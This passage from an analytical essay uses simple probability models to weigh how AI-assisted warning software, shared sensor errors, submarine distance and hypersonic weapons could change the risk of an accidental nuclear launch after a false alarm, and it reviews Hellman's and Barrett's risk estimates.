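AI could push the result in either direction. Weapons that arrive sooner or avoid detection for longer reduce *w*, while software that quickly finds a faulty sensor reduces *y*. Only the ratio of *w* to *y* matters, so doubling the speed of checks cancels out halving the decision time. The number of alarms has a weaker effect. In the starting case, software sensitive enough to double the number of alarms would raise the chance of an unresolved alarm from 5% to about 10%, far less than halving the decision time would.

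The formula assumes that an alarm which has lasted five minutes is no harder to resolve than a new one. Barrett and colleagues say that they chose this pattern mainly for mathematical reasons and that it should be tested against data. The assumption is probably wrong, because officers can dismiss most alarms almost immediately, while a few are puzzling.

Suppose that 90% of alarms are easy and take one minute to resolve on average, while the other 10% are hard and take 11 minutes. The overall average is still two minutes, but with ten minutes to decide, the chance of at least one unresolved alarm in the crisis is 28% instead of 5%. With five minutes, it is 43%. If software resolved all the easy alarms instantly, the average time would fall by nearly half, but the chance with five minutes to decide would fall only from 43% to 40%. Such a system would do almost nothing about the hard alarms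 that could start a war, yet a contractor could truthfully advertise that it nearly halves the average time to resolve an alarm.

The model also assumes that alarms arrive at the same rate in a crisis as in calm times. In a crisis, forces move, operators work with unfamiliar procedures, and an enemy may attack computer networks. These changes would probably produce more alarms and make each one harder to resolve.

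### Errors that two sensors share

Requiring a second kind of sensor greatly reduces the calculated risk of accidental war. Marsh compared the two launch policies using the six threat assessment conferences that NORAD held between 1978 and 1980, which she treated as about one false alarm a year. Under a launch-on-warning policy, an accidental war could come after an average of one year if the president acted on every such alarm. Under a launch-under-attack policy, two false alarms would have to overlap for long enough to carry out a launch. For land-based missiles, the second alarm had to come within 27 minutes of the first. A year contains 19,467 periods of 27 minutes, so Marsh put the average time to an accidental war at 19,467 years or more.

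Almost all of that improvement comes from assuming that the alarms are independent. If one false alarm in 100 has a cause that triggers both kinds of sensor, the average wait at one alarm a year falls from 19,467 years to about 100.

The same applies to any pair of safeguards. If two independent sensors each err once in 1,000 readings, they err together once in a million. If 1% of each sensor's errors have a cause shared with the other, they err together about 11 times in a million. This is called common-cause failure, and improving each sensor separately does little to prevent it. Making the independent errors ten times rarer would only reduce the joint errors from about 11 in a million to about 10.

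AI could make each sensor more accurate but increase the share of errors that have a common cause. Suppose that the same software processes both sensors' data and makes each sensor ten times more accurate, so that it errs once in 10,000 readings. If the share of errors with a common cause rises from 1% to 10%, both sensors will still err together about ten times in a million readings. Tests of each sensor alone would show a tenfold improvement, but the chance of a false warning that both sensors confirm would hardly change.

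*False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a later RAND paper by Barrett, gives examples of causes that a two-sensor rule would miss. One is a fault outside the sensors, such as the computer chip that failed in 1980. Another is a real missile that isn't part of a nuclear attack. If the United States fired a long-range missile with a conventional warhead, Russian satellites would detect its heat and Russian radars would track it. Both detections would be correct, but Russian officers could still mistake the missile for part of a nuclear attack.

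Waiting for explosions before launching is a better safeguard, but it can also lead to a mistaken launch. Barrett describes a terrorist nuclear bomb near Moscow during a crisis, which could cause both the explosion and the loss of contact that Perimeter requires before a launch. A large meteor could also resemble a nuclear explosion. In October 1990, US satellites recorded an asteroid exploding over the Pacific as a possible nuclear event, and the Pentagon took several months to identify it.

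### Submarines and patrol distance

Decision time depends most on where a missile is launched. In Marsh's analysis, a submarine that fires from 500 miles off the coast instead of 1,000 leaves the president no time to decide. A lower flight path also shortens decision time, because radar detects the missile later.

Barrett and colleagues therefore tested a proposal to keep missile submarines far from the other country's coast. Both sides' submarine missiles can reach their targets from that distance, and would take about as long to arrive as land-based missiles. The change would have to be credible to the other side.

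| Version | Submarines where they are now | One country moves its submarines | Both countries move them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch possible in calm times | 0.9% a year | 0.5% a year | 0.3% a year |
| Launch possible only in a crisis | 0.3% a year | 0.1% a year | 0.03% a year |

The tenfold reduction in the last row follows from the formula. With the best guesses for the United States, the chance that an alarm stays unresolved falls from 40% for a launch from a nearby submarine to 0.3% for a distant launch. This comparison depends much less on the doubtful launch probabilities than the absolute percentages do.

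Verifying such a promise would be difficult, since a missile submarine's main protection is that nobody knows where it is. A country might also exploit the other's trust by moving a submarine close to the coast for a surprise attack. Barrett and colleagues compared the proposal with one by Podvig, in which each country secretly takes its missiles off alert for part of the time. If both did so half the time, the main estimate would fall from 0.9% to 0.5%. Neither country would have to reveal where its submarines were, but each would have to hide its changes in alert from the other.

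### Whether hypersonic weapons cut decision time

Singer claims in AI Frontiers that hypersonic weapons leave leaders less than ten minutes to decide, but he gives no calculation. He accepts that these weapons are not much faster than intercontinental missiles, so the claim depends on their being detected later. It would be alarming if it were true in general, because in the starting example, cutting the decision time from ten minutes to five multiplies the chance of an unresolved alarm by nine.

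A rocket carries a hypersonic glider up and releases it, and the glider then flies through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. Tracy and Wright (2020), in *Modelling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, found that gliders cross intercontinental distances more slowly than comparable ballistic missiles on low, flat paths. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Slowing the Hypersonic Arms Race* (2021) relies on that study to argue that gliders take longer to reach their targets than existing missiles and that existing satellites can detect them. Tracy worked for the organization, so the two findings are not independent.

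Breaking Defense (2021) points out that gliders are much more maneuverable than ballistic missiles, which makes them harder to track and shoot down. It adds that the study does not cover hypersonic cruise missiles, which use engines throughout their flight and travel lower and more slowly.

Much of the disagreement depends on which sensor's detection is counted as the start of decision time. A satellite can detect the heat of the rocket that launches a glider, as it can for any other missile. A radar can't detect the glider until it comes over the horizon. Because the Earth is curved, a warhead 1,000 kilometers up comes into a radar's view about 3,700 kilometers away, but a glider 50 kilometers up does so only about 800 kilometers away. At an illustrative speed of 5 kilometers a second, the glider covers that distance in less than three minutes.

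Singer's figure is therefore plausible for a country that has only radars, or one that insists on radar confirmation before it launches, but it does not hold generally for countries with working warning satellites. The greater danger may be that such a country abandons radar confirmation and relies on satellites alone, moving from launch under attack to launch on warning.

Gliders could also make an alarm harder to resolve. Officers can calculate where a ballistic missile will land, but a glider can turn, so they may not know which country it is heading for until late in its flight. In the formula, doubling the time needed to resolve an alarm has the same effect as halving the time available. If officers need four minutes instead of two, a ten-minute decision time again gives a 49% chance of an unresolved alarm during the crisis.

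Very short warning times are not new. In 1983, according to Marsh, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences complained that new American missiles in Europe would cut the time for avoiding a nuclear confrontation from about 30 minutes to between five and seven. He said the Soviet Union would respond with a policy of automatic retaliation. Marsh noted that submarines had already reduced the time to about the same level. The missiles in Europe were dangerous because they were close to their targets, as a hypersonic weapon based nearby would be.

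### What better warning software could gain

Software can do little to speed up the slowest parts of a warning. In Marsh's timeline, much of the delay comes from waiting for the satellite and then the radar to detect the missile. Cutting the computer evaluation and the three conferences would save at most 3.5 minutes, and it would remove the calls in which people caught the errors of 1979 and 1980.

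Checking alarms faster is more promising than adding decision time. For an apparent submarine attack on the United States, two extra minutes of decision time would lower the chance of an unresolved alarm in a crisis from 96% to 84%. Cutting the average time to resolve an alarm from 3.5 minutes to one, the lowest value in Barrett and colleagues' range, would lower that chance to 27%. For Russia, where the best guess for decision time is zero, faster checking would not help. Russian leaders would need submarines to stay farther away or would have to accept waiting until after an explosion.

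Hardware can also provide better information. Barrett reports that in November 2015 Russia had only one working early warning satellite in a high elliptical orbit and none in a fixed position above the Earth. An alarm from a single satellite is hard to check, especially if the satellite then moves out of position or fails. Barrett suggests that the United States could let Russia place launch sensors on or near American missile silos. If a Russian satellite falsely indicated a launch from one of those silos, the sensor there could show within seconds that no missile had left. This would work without AI, although Russian officers would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the sensors, and the sensors would not cover missiles launched from submarines.

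### Forecasts of nuclear war

Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, has tried to estimate the risk of nuclear war from all causes. His *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* argues that we can learn from near misses even though the disaster has not happened. His example is the Concorde airliner, which had no fatal crashes before July 2000, so an analyst who looked only at its safety record would have missed the danger. Its tires had been failing at between 10 and 100 times the rate of those on ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of these failures had punctured a fuel tank. The July 2000 crash began in the same way.

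Hellman puts the risk of nuclear deterrence failing at roughly 1% a year. Two facts he cites lead to a similar figure, although the calculation is not his. The Cuban missile crisis was the only crisis of its severity in the 66 years after 1955, and President Kennedy later put the chance that it would lead to war at between one in three and one in two. Multiplying one crisis in 66 years by those odds gives 0.5% to 0.8% a year. At 1% a year, a child born today would have a 57% chance of experiencing a nuclear war over an 85-year life.

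The calculation is easy to follow, but its second number is one man's guess about a crisis he managed. Some of Hellman's other inputs are weaker. He suggests a roughly 25% chance that the submarine B-59 would have used its nuclear torpedo, partly because one of the two officers in the reported argument wanted to fire it. If the communications officer's account is right, the crew never came close to firing on purpose, and the chance would be far lower.

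Barrett and colleagues point out that Hellman's 1% is close to their own median of 0.9%. The agreement is less reassuring than it seems, because they took their estimate of how often crises occur from Hellman. The two figures also measure different things, since Hellman included deliberate war and Barrett and colleagues counted only war caused by false warnings. If both figures were right, deliberate war would add almost nothing to the total, which is hard to believe given how many of the known crises were deliberate.

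None of these estimates isolates AI's share of the risk. Hellman's figure covers every cause, the 1986 and 2013 models have no separate input for AI, and the Carnegie estimates are for whole crises. Comparing an estimate from before AI with a newer one would not isolate it either, because the political situation and the choice of experts would also differ.

It would make more sense to run one model twice, changing only the inputs that AI affects, and compare the results. The unknown chance that a leader would launch then largely cancels out. In the earlier example, cutting the decision time from ten minutes to five makes an unresolved alarm about nine times as likely. The risk of a launch in response to one rises by the same factor, whether a leader would launch on one such alarm in two or one in 1,000. The comparison would not hold if AI also made leaders more likely to believe the alarms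 that remain.

Users can change the inputs to Barrett and colleagues' model, so such a comparison would be easy to run, but the inputs are harder to get. Armed forces could supply some of them by measuring how long their warning crews take to resolve simulated alarms with and without AI, and by recording the slowest times as well as the average.
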